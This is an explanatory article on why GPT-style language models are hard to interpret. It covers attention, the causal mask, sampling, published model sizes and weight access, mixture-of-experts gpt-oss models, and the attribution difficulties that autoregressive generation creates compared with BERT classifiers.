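# Interpreting GPT models: why text written one token at a time is hard to explain, and which methods have been tried

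## What does a GPT model do when it writes a word?

GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models are a series of language models from OpenAI, whose best-known early members are GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. When a GPT model writes, it predicts these probabilities, a selection rule uses them to pick a word and add it to the text, and the model predicts again. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. Interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, why such a model produces the output it does.

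The network that makes the prediction is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for translating between languages. Their version had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. GPT models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture, and lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude alongside GPT. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4, so the numbers below come from the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers.

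### From text to lists of numbers

Before a GPT model can continue the prompt "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt makes five tokens. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), builds its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and keeps merging sequences that often occur together. GPT-2's vocabulary ended up with 50,257 tokens. Common English words get a token each, usually with the preceding space attached. Rarer words break into pieces, and the tokens can represent any string of text. Other languages tend to break up more. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

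The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, each row holds 768 numbers. Attention has no built-in way to represent word order, so the model also adds to each token's row a list of numbers that encodes the token's position. The prompt is now five lists of 768 numbers.

Each list is the start of a residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it, computes a result, and adds that result back. Layers don't overwrite the stream, but one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. The list at a position is therefore always the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Much interpretability work depends on this.

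### Attention heads, the causal mask and MLP layers

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, 12 per layer in the smallest GPT-2, and they are the only components that carry information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position *j* it may use, divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d_h$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

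$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad j \le i$$

The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them. Researchers can study either process on its own.

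The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. In practice the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before it computes the weights. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get zero weight. Suppose the second of three positions has scaled scores of 1, 2 and 3. Without a mask the weights would be about .09, .24 and .67, so most of the information would come from the third position. With the mask, the third weight is zero and the first two become .27 and .73. In the example prompt, "long" can draw only on "So" and itself.

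Only the last position, "for", has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which traces how a trigger makes a decoder-only model change language, therefore treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). It processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

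$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the nonlinear function *g* transforms each of them separately, and $W_{out}$ reduces the result to 768 numbers for the stream. The 3,072 values in the middle are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that one could rotate the axes of a purely linear layer without changing its output, so there would be no particular reason to expect its individual units to be meaningful. Applying *g* to each neuron separately breaks that symmetry, which makes a single neuron more likely to represent something but does not guarantee it.

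### From scores to a word

After the twelfth layer the model multiplies the final list at the last position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Out come 50,257 scores, one per token in the vocabulary, which are the logits. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = \Big( x_n + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs} \Big) W_U$$

Here $x_n$ is the embedding at the last position. For the smallest GPT-2, the bracket has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. In principle, one can calculate how much each term added to the score of a particular word. But the model also rescales the stream just before this step, so the split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. A term's direct contribution also leaves out any effect it had by changing the input of later layers.

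The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It usually includes a setting called temperature, *T*:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w / T)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v / T)}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token *w* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. These are teaching figures, since the four already sum to 1 and a real softmax leaves something for each of the other 50,253 tokens.

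The network's work ends with the probabilities. Choosing a token is the job of a separate rule, and the rule makes a large difference to the text:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Setting the temperature to zero amounts to the same thing.
- Pure sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about one time in twelve.
- Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens.
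- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach some total. With a total of .9 it keeps "all", "the" and "your", which sum to .92, and drops "that".

Temperature changes the words' probabilities before one is drawn. At *T* = 1, "all" is 1.33 times as likely as "the". At *T* = 0.5 that ratio is squared, to 1.78, and at *T* = 2 it shrinks to 1.15. A teaching example in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides shows why people use rules that fall between greedy decoding, which always takes the top word, and pure sampling. For a sentence that begins "The city of Paris is", the greedy continuation is "the capital of France", nucleus sampling gives a remark about the city's architecture, and pure sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Wolfram (2023) tried both greedy decoding and sampling on the simplest GPT-2 and judged the sampled text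 better, though "still at best a bit weird".

A written word therefore has two causes to explain: the distribution the network produced and the rule, often partly random, that picked a word from it. If the model writes "your", the network's computation explains why "your" had a probability of .15, but the random draw is why "your" was picked over "all" on this occasion.

### The token goes back in

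Say the rule picks "all". The input is now "So long and thanks for all", and the model runs again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the new probabilities are .77 for "the", .17 for "your", .04 for "our" and .02 for "of". The chance of getting "all the" as the next two tokens is the product:

$$P(\text{all the} \mid \text{prompt}) = .44 \times .77 \approx .34$$

The same rule, applied from the first token to the last, gives the probability of a whole text:

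$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

Here $w_k$ is the *k*-th of the text's *n* tokens, and $w_{<k}$ is its prefix, the tokens before it. The first token's prefix is empty.

In this example, greedy decoding finds the most probable pair of words, "all the". No pair that starts with "the" can have a probability above .33, even if its second word is certain. But picking the most probable word at each step does not always give the most probable text. If "the" had followed "all" with a probability of only .5, the probability of "all the" would have been .22, and a pair starting with "the" could have been more probable.

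The formula also describes training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because the mask blocks access to later tokens, the model can predict the next token at every position in a single pass without using the answers. GPT-2 can take in up to 1,024 tokens at once, so a full-length passage provides about a thousand predictions to train on.

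When "all" is added as the sixth token, the numbers at the first five positions stay the same, because the mask prevents them from depending on later positions. Software that runs these models therefore stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache. For the smallest GPT-2, the cache holds 12 layers × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token. Only "all" has to pass through the twelve layers. Its queries are compared with the stored keys, its heads average the stored values along with its own, and its keys and values are added to the cache. The model still computes the MLP outputs for "all", the logits and the choice of the next token anew.

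Information passes from one step to the next in two ways. The first is through the stored keys and values, which let a later position use intermediate results that the model computed earlier but never put into words. This information only moves up through the layers. A head in layer 8 uses keys and values computed from the output of layer 7 at earlier positions, so they can affect only layer 8 and above. The second is through the written token, which is the only way the last layer's result can get back to the first layer. The token carries little of that result, because the 50,257 probabilities are reduced to one choice and the token doesn't record whether another, such as "the", was almost as likely.

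A GPT model's weights don't change while it writes, so it can only identify its task from the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, uses the term "in-context learning" for a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, such as a few English sentences with their French translations.

### BERT, the same parts without the mask

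Much of the early work on explaining transformers dealt with BERT, a different model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder-only model, so each position attends to the whole text, both before and after it. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller version the same size as the first GPT so that they could compare the two, and they describe the architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking.

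Without a mask to hide later tokens, next-word prediction is useless as a training task because each position could copy the answer from the next one. BERT has no such mask, so it learns to fill in blanks instead. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the originals. The procedure replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues included the last two groups to reduce the mismatch between training and use, since the blank marker never appears in use. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source.

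People typically use BERT to sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Every input begins with a classification token, and a small classifier takes BERT's final list of numbers at that position as input. Sorting into two categories adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 classifier weights to the smaller BERT. The user then trains the whole network briefly on labeled examples, which took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single Google TPU, a specialized AI processor. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 and the first GPT 75.1. Attention in both directions probably accounts for part of the gap, but BERT's training data also included Wikipedia, unlike the first GPT's.

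A BERT classifier processes a review in one pass and returns one label from a short fixed list. A GPT model prompted to assess the same review may make two hundred passes, one for each token it writes. Each pass has about 50,000 possible outcomes and depends on the results of the earlier ones.

### What there is to explain

The arithmetic above can be inspected in any model whose weights are available. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 can print every number it computes to produce "all", but there is no explanation of those numbers that a person could understand and use.

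Such an account may explain a single output, such as why "all" got .44 after this prompt. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, call this a local explanation, as opposed to a global one, which covers the model's overall behavior. An account can also fall between the two and explain a component, such as what one attention head does across thousands of texts. Ferrando and colleagues divide the methods into those that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information held in the activations. The most ambitious approach is mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage and colleagues compare to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

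Any explanation can convince people and still be wrong. Palikhe and colleagues distinguish plausibility, how sensible an explanation seems to a human, from faithfulness, how well it matches what the model computed. For example, a reader who knows Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* will readily believe that a model continues the prompt with "all" because it has memorized the title. That may be right, but "thanks for all" is also a common English phrase, and a model that had never encountered the book might still rank "all" first.

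## How large did GPT models become, and who can look inside them?

If someone suspects that GPT-2 writes "all" after "So long and thanks for" because it memorized a book title, they can test this by changing the numbers inside the network while it runs and seeing whether "all" becomes less likely. Outside researchers have never been able to do this with GPT-3 or GPT-4. Between 2019 and 2023, GPT models became far larger and OpenAI stopped releasing them. Both changes made the models harder to explain, for different reasons.

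### The published sizes

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Its width is the number of values in the residual stream at each position.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Context (tokens) | Training data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 768 | 1,024 | About 8 million web documents | Weights public |
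| GPT-2 medium (2019) | 355 million | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 | Same | Weights public |
| GPT-2 large (2019) | 774 million | 36 | 20 | 1,280 | 1,024 | Same | Weights public |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.56 billion | 48 | 25 | 1,600 | 1,024 | Same | Weights public |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 96 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 300 billion tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia | Interface only |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 16,000 in a late-2023 version | Undisclosed | Interface only |
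| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 8,192 in the standard version | Public and licensed data, amount undisclosed | Interface only |

The layer counts and widths come from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. GPT-2's head counts come from *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), which compares 17 open models. Older texts often list the two smallest GPT-2 models at 117 and 345 million parameters, figures that OpenAI published and later corrected.

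OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token and then trained further on human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute and how it built the dataset. It never published a size for GPT-3.5 either. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

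The same document does explain how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance. The company trained much smaller models with the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

*C* is the computation used in training, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, here on OpenAI's own code. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The published graph doesn't reveal how much computation GPT-4 used, because it uses units in which GPT-4 equals 1. A forecast of average error also doesn't explain how the network arrives at a particular word, and some individual abilities don't follow a smooth curve. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

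### Counting the parts

For GPT-2 and GPT-3, one can work out where the parameters are. With a width of *d*, the query, key, value and output matrices of a layer's attention heads hold $d^2$ weights each, and the two MLP matrices hold $4d^2$ each. That makes $12d^2$ per layer. For GPT-3's 96 layers:

$$12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 174 \text{ billion}$$

Nearly all of the remaining billion is the embedding matrix. Two thirds of the weights in every layer belong to the MLP.

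People trying to explain GPT-3 work with its components and rarely with single weights. Brown and colleagues made its MLP layers four times as wide as its residual stream, the same ratio as in GPT-2, so both kinds of component are easy to count.

| Model | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 = 144 | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 16 = 384 | 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 |
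| GPT-2 large | 36 × 20 = 720 | 36 × 5,120 = 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 = 1,200 | 48 × 6,400 = 307,200 |
| GPT-3 | 96 × 96 = 9,216 | 96 × 49,152 = 4,718,592 |

Someone who spent one minute on each neuron would need about 15 working weeks to get through GPT-2 small, which is tedious but possible. GPT-3 would take about 39 working years.

The number of possible connections between components grows even faster. A head can affect any head in a later layer through the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads in each, or 9,504 possible connections. GPT-3 has 4,560 pairs of layers with 9,216 pairs of heads in each, or about 42 million. So GPT-3 has 64 times as many heads but more than 4,000 times as many possible connections. Most of them probably matter little for any given word, but researchers don't know in advance which ones matter.

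### From open weights to an interface

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse such as automated disinformation. According to OpenAI's six-month review, the small model came out in February 2019, the medium one in May and the large one in August. GPT-2 XL followed in November, with code and weights. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of XL's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the large model, suggesting that the last increase in size made little difference to credibility.

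With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing the weights and instead offered an interface that takes text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. An outsider can change the prompt and see how the answer changes, but can't read an attention pattern, switch off a neuron or compute how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. Many different internal computations could produce the same answers, and experiments on prompts alone often can't distinguish them.

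Most outside work on the insides of GPT models, including the best-known attempts to trace complete circuits, therefore stayed with GPT-2. Other work moved to open imitations. The research group EleutherAI built GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and Meta built a series called OPT. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-2 XL, but only 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16) to XL's 1,200, because its designers chose fewer, larger heads. The number of heads is therefore a poor guide to a model's size, and a claim about "a head" may not mean quite the same thing in two models.

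*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* illustrates how access shapes research. The study compares brain scans with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next. Calculating surprisal requires a probability for every word, including very unlikely ones. All 17 models in the study have public weights (four sizes of GPT-2, five EleutherAI models and eight sizes of OPT), and the study does not include GPT-3 or GPT-4.

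Researchers can also retrain a model from scratch if its design is published. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) did this with GPT-2 small and medium, using 117 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then trained GPT-2 small on samples of about 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. This showed how attention patterns developed during training and how they depended on the data. Outside researchers can't do the same with GPT-4, because its architecture and training data are secret.

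OpenAI's staff have access to GPT-4's activations and have published some work on them, notably a sparse autoencoder that splits the activations into thousands or millions of candidate features. Outsiders can read the results but can't run the same analysis on the model.

### The open-weight models of 2025

Until August 2025, GPT-2 was the newest language model whose weights OpenAI had released. That month it released the weights of two more, under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as building on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller 20.9 billion. OpenAI later added gpt-oss-safeguard, a version that classifies text according to a written content policy.

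For anyone studying their internals, the biggest difference between the gpt-oss models and GPT-2 is that the gpt-oss models are "mixture-of-experts" models. Each layer of GPT-2 has one MLP, while each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 smaller ones, called experts. At each position, a router computes a score for every expert from the residual stream. The model runs only the four experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those four scores. As a result, each token uses only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters.

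The larger model has 36 × 64 = 2,304 attention heads, a quarter of GPT-3's total. OpenAI doesn't list a neuron count, but the published MLP parameter total works out to about 2,880 neurons per expert. That gives:

$$36 \times 128 \times 2{,}880 \approx 13.3 \text{ million neurons in all}$$

$$36 \times 4 \times 2{,}880 = 414{,}720 \text{ in use for any one token}$$

The model therefore has nearly three times as many neurons as GPT-3, but uses fewer than a tenth as many on a given token as GPT-3 does. However, an explanation also has to cover which experts the router selects, because a neuron may have no effect on a sentence simply because its expert was never selected.

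Attention also works differently in gpt-oss than in GPT-2. Groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values, so a researcher can't study each head's keys and values separately. Every other layer restricts attention to a window of 128 tokens. Each head also has a learned extra term in the denominator of the softmax, so its attention weights can add up to less than 1. When no position contains useful information, a gpt-oss head can therefore put almost no weight on any of them, while a GPT-2 head must still distribute its full weight among them.

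These models are also practical to run. OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each, so gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's weights, at the more usual 16 bits each, would take up 350 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 was too large to fit on the organizers' test server for some benchmarks with secret answers.

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but not their training data. It says only that it trained them on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, so outsiders can't search the training set for a sentence they suspect a model of memorizing. The models also write at length before answering. On AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, and each token takes a separate pass through the model that would need explaining.

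Results from gpt-oss may not apply to GPT-4. OpenAI made both models, but outsiders can't tell how similar they are because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture.

### GPT-4 leaves service

Even access through OpenAI's interface was temporary. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of shutdown dates, the original GPT-3 went offline on January 4, 2024, along with early GPT-3.5 models. The first version of GPT-4 followed on March 26, 2026. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the remaining versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and by mid-November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a later model despite its name, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it remains available to programmers until January 14, 2027.

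Model shutdowns affect science as well as customers. Most people can no longer repeat a published experiment on how GPT-4 responded to a set of prompts, although OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown under a commercial arrangement. GPT-2, which is four years older than GPT-4, is still free to download, so an experiment on it from 2019 should still run today. OpenAI is also starting to retire models quickly. The first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down after sixteen months, on December 11, 2026.

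OpenAI publishes mainly what customers need to know about its current models. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Xinhua report *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (吴, 2026) lists the model's context of 1.05 million tokens, its maximum output of 128,000 tokens, its prices, and the kinds of input it accepts, but gives no parameter count. OpenAI did not release the weights of Astra or of the other GPT models it announced that autumn, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

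Context length alone gives some idea of the problem. One GPT-2 head produces about 525,000 attention weights for a full-length text of 1,024 tokens. A head that attended to every earlier position in a text of 1.05 million tokens would produce about 550 billion. Whether GPT-6 Astra has any such heads is not public.

### BERT-large is the size of GPT-2 medium

The encoder models in common use stayed small while GPT models grew. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, and GPT-3 is about 515 times its size. When people say that BERT is easier to explain than GPT-4, they are comparing models that differ greatly in size as well as architecture. GPT-4 also had further training on human feedback, accepts images, and has secret weights. Any of these could account for part of the difference in how easy the two models are to explain.

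BERT-large and GPT-2 medium make a fairer comparison because both have 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and a width of 1,024. Each has 384 attention heads in total and 98,304 MLP neurons, and anyone can download either model. If GPT-2 medium is harder to explain than BERT-large, size can't be the reason. The reason might be the causal mask or the way each generated token is fed back in, although the two models also learned from different texts and by different tasks.

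To isolate the effect of size, one would compare models from a single family. The four GPT-2 models are suitable, but the largest is only 13 times the size of the smallest. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. They would have been excellent for studying how a model's insides change with size, but OpenAI didn't release the weights of any of them.

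### What size makes harder

The most obvious problem with studying larger models is the amount of computation it takes. A common experiment is to disable one attention head, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every head takes 144 runs on GPT-2 small and 9,216 on GPT-3. Each run on GPT-3 takes roughly 1,400 times as much computation, so the whole experiment takes about 90,000 times as much for a single prompt. A wealthy company could pay for that, but a university group would probably have to look for shortcuts.

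Larger models can also do things that small ones can't, so researchers can't study those abilities in small models. LAMBADA is a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues put a few solved fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 10 points, to 86.4%, but the accuracy of their smallest model, about the size of GPT-2 small, fell by almost 20 points.

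Other analyses don't get harder in principle. GPT-3's logits are still a sum of contributions, with 9,313 terms where GPT-2 small has 157. A computer can easily calculate and rank them all, and if a handful account for most of a prediction, the person reading the list has about as much work as before. Size is a much bigger obstacle to methods that need a person to judge every component than to methods that a computer can run unaided.

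A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons must use some neurons for several unrelated purposes, which makes those neurons hard to name. Size might reduce this problem, because a larger network has more neurons and each could have a clearer role. Some researchers claim that single neurons in large models are interpretable. But a larger network also learns more. From GPT-2 small to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew about 1,400-fold, while the number of neurons grew only 128-fold and the width of the residual stream 16-fold. If a model's knowledge grows roughly in step with its parameters, GPT-3 has to represent more concepts per neuron than GPT-2 small.

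## Why is a model that writes text harder to explain than one that classifies it?

BERT-large and GPT-2 medium are the same size, but people mostly use BERT to label text and GPT-2 to write it. GPT-2 also has a causal mask, so comparing the two models doesn't show whether a difficulty in explaining GPT-2 comes from the mask or from generating text. A GPT model can separate the two, because it can classify text without generating any. The first GPT did this to earn its GLUE average of 75.1, and it still had a causal mask. If a difficulty goes away when a GPT model only has to choose a label, it comes from generating text and not from the mask.

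By that test, generating text causes most of the difficulty. The output is long, each written token becomes an input, sampling can give a different text every time, and explanations are harder to check. The mask causes a separate problem because information about a word may end up at a later position. Explaining a larger model also takes more computation, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues note in *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), but this would also be true of an equally large BERT.

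### A long output needs many scores

One common kind of explanation gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to the output. When a model writes, every token of the answer needs its own set of scores, and the sets keep growing because the answer's earlier tokens are inputs too. For a prompt of *n* tokens and an answer of *m* tokens, the total is:

$$nm + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

| Task | Input tokens | Outputs | Scores |
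|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short review | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Label a long document | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Answer a long prompt | 1,000 | 300 | 344,850 |
| Reason at length about a short problem | 200 | 20,000 | 203,990,000 |

The 300-token answer needs 300,000 scores for the prompt and 44,850 for the model's own earlier tokens. The output in the last row is about as long as what gpt-oss-20b writes for a competition math problem, and 98% of the scores in that row are for the model's own text. The mask does not affect these totals, since a GPT model that labels the short review with a single token needs 20 scores, like BERT, plus a few for the instructions in its prompt.

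One way to shorten the list is to explain the whole answer at once. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens and gives each input token one score for the sum. That leaves 1,000 scores to read instead of 300,000, though the computation still grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. The combined scores also hide which part of the prompt affected which part of the answer. For example, a name in the prompt might strongly affect only one of the answer's 300 tokens, but its score wouldn't show which one.

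Another way is to explain only some of the tokens. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) argues that function words such as "a" often aren't worth explaining, because little in the preceding text determines them. It proposes having people choose which tokens to explain. This seems sensible, but it adds a human judgment that isn't needed when explaining a single label.

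### Written tokens become causes

A word in the prompt can affect the third token of an answer by four routes: directly, through the first token, through the second, or through both in turn. For the 300th token there are $2^{299}$ routes, or about $10^{90}$. A computer can add up the influence along all of them without listing each one, but many methods ignore the indirect routes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of summing the prompt's direct influence at each step, because this leaves out the influence that passes through tokens the model has already written.

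Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 (7 × 13) is prime, and the random draw picks "Yes" even though "No" was more probable. The model then predicts the rest of the answer from a text that contains "Yes", so it may well argue that 91 is prime. The random draw partly caused that argument, but a reader couldn't tell this from the prompt or the argument.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, corrupted tokens in the training data to separate a token's two roles, as a prediction target and as context for later tokens. They found that making a corrupted token easier to predict reduced the damage it did as a target but increased the damage it did as context. They point out that a model generating text picks each token for its fit with the text before it. The model then writes the continuation to fit that token, so nothing independent tests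 whether the token is good context. A wrong token that looks natural may therefore be the hardest to trace as the source of a later error.

### The same prompt can give different texts

Jurafsky and Martin's probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for" were .44, .33, .15 and .08. If a program samples from them twice, the chance that it picks the same word both times is:

$$.44^2 + .33^2 + .15^2 + .08^2 \approx .33$$

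The next token is often much more predictable than this, but small chances of two runs differing add up over a long text. If two runs had a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, they would produce identical 300-token answers only about one time in 20. A BERT classifier normally returns the same label each time it is given the same text.

Amara and colleagues note that standard methods explain one next token, so a different random seed can change both the token and the entire explanation. They suggest explaining the probabilities of the top *k* tokens instead of only the sampled token. Greedy decoding also removes the randomness. Another option is to take a finished text as given and explain the probability of each of its tokens.

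The last approach is reasonable for many purposes, but it covers only one of the texts the model might have written. Someone who asks why a chatbot refused a request may also want to know whether it would refuse again, which a single refusal can't show.

### Checking an explanation is harder

Suppose an explanation attributes a classifier's negative label for a review to the word "dull". A researcher can test this by deleting "dull" and checking whether the label flips. With a model that writes text, deleting a word from the prompt will often change something in a 300-token answer, and the researcher then has to decide whether "the film was slow" and "the film dragged" count as the same answer. Amara and colleagues list how to measure a change in the prediction as one of 17 open challenges.

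They propose testing explanations on pairs of prompts that differ in one important word. In one pair, an unfinished sentence calls a grandmother "loving" in one version and "strict" in the other, then breaks off just before naming a contrasting trait. The changed word should affect which trait the model names, so a good explanation should give that word a high score. They knew of no comprehensive collection of such pairs in 2024. Writing the pairs also takes care, because changing the number or order of the tokens can alter the scores directly, even if the prediction stays the same.

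Classifiers don't come with correct explanations to check against either. Palikhe and colleagues write that true explanations are typically unavailable for large language models, and they count BERT among these. A correct label shows that a classifier got a review right, but not why. Explanations of generated text are harder to check mainly because the available tests are harder to interpret.

### What the causal mask changes

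When BERT reads the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy", the list of numbers it computes at "bank" can draw on "steep" and "muddy", so it can represent a riverbank. GPT-2 computes its list at "bank" from "The bank" alone and never revises it. Only the lists at "steep" or later can reflect which kind of bank is meant, so someone looking for where GPT-2 represents the riverbank has to search those later positions, even if GPT-2 is only classifying the sentence.

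The contrast with BERT is only partial, because two-way attention lets a model keep information about a word at that word's position but doesn't force it to. Palikhe and colleagues describe work by Mohebbi and others, which found that BERT uses the token that ends the sentence to encode the tense of verbs and whether nouns are singular or plural.

### Does the current token get lost?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, made the most direct comparison of what the two kinds of model hold at each position. They trained separate small transformers, with six layers and a width of 512, to predict the next token, to fill in masked tokens as BERT does, and to translate. All three tasks used the same training sentences, basic architecture and initial weights.

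They then collected the lists of numbers at 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and sorted the lists from each layer into 10,000 clusters. If a layer represents the current token clearly, the cluster *C* should reveal which token *X* the list came from. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

$$I(X;C) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\, \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the current token fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. In the translation encoder it fell only slightly. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, which mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of the words most easily confused with it and checked whether each occurrence's nearest neighbors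 were the same word. The upper layers of the next-token model did not separate "is", "are", "was" and "were", but the masked model did.

In GPT-2, this means that the list of numbers for a word near the top of the network mostly represents the next word, not the word itself. Voita and colleagues concluded that next-token models represent both earlier and later text poorly, because the models discard information about the earlier text and have no access to the later text. They suggested that this may be why training like BERT's produced better general-purpose representations.

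The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the training task, because the next-token and masked models differed in both. The translation encoder helps a little, because it had two-way attention like the masked model, yet information about the current token did not recover in its top layers. The masked model's recovery therefore probably comes from predicting hidden tokens rather than from two-way attention itself. The training task seems to matter in newer models too. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to restore whole sequences have much more redundancy in their early layers than next-token models.

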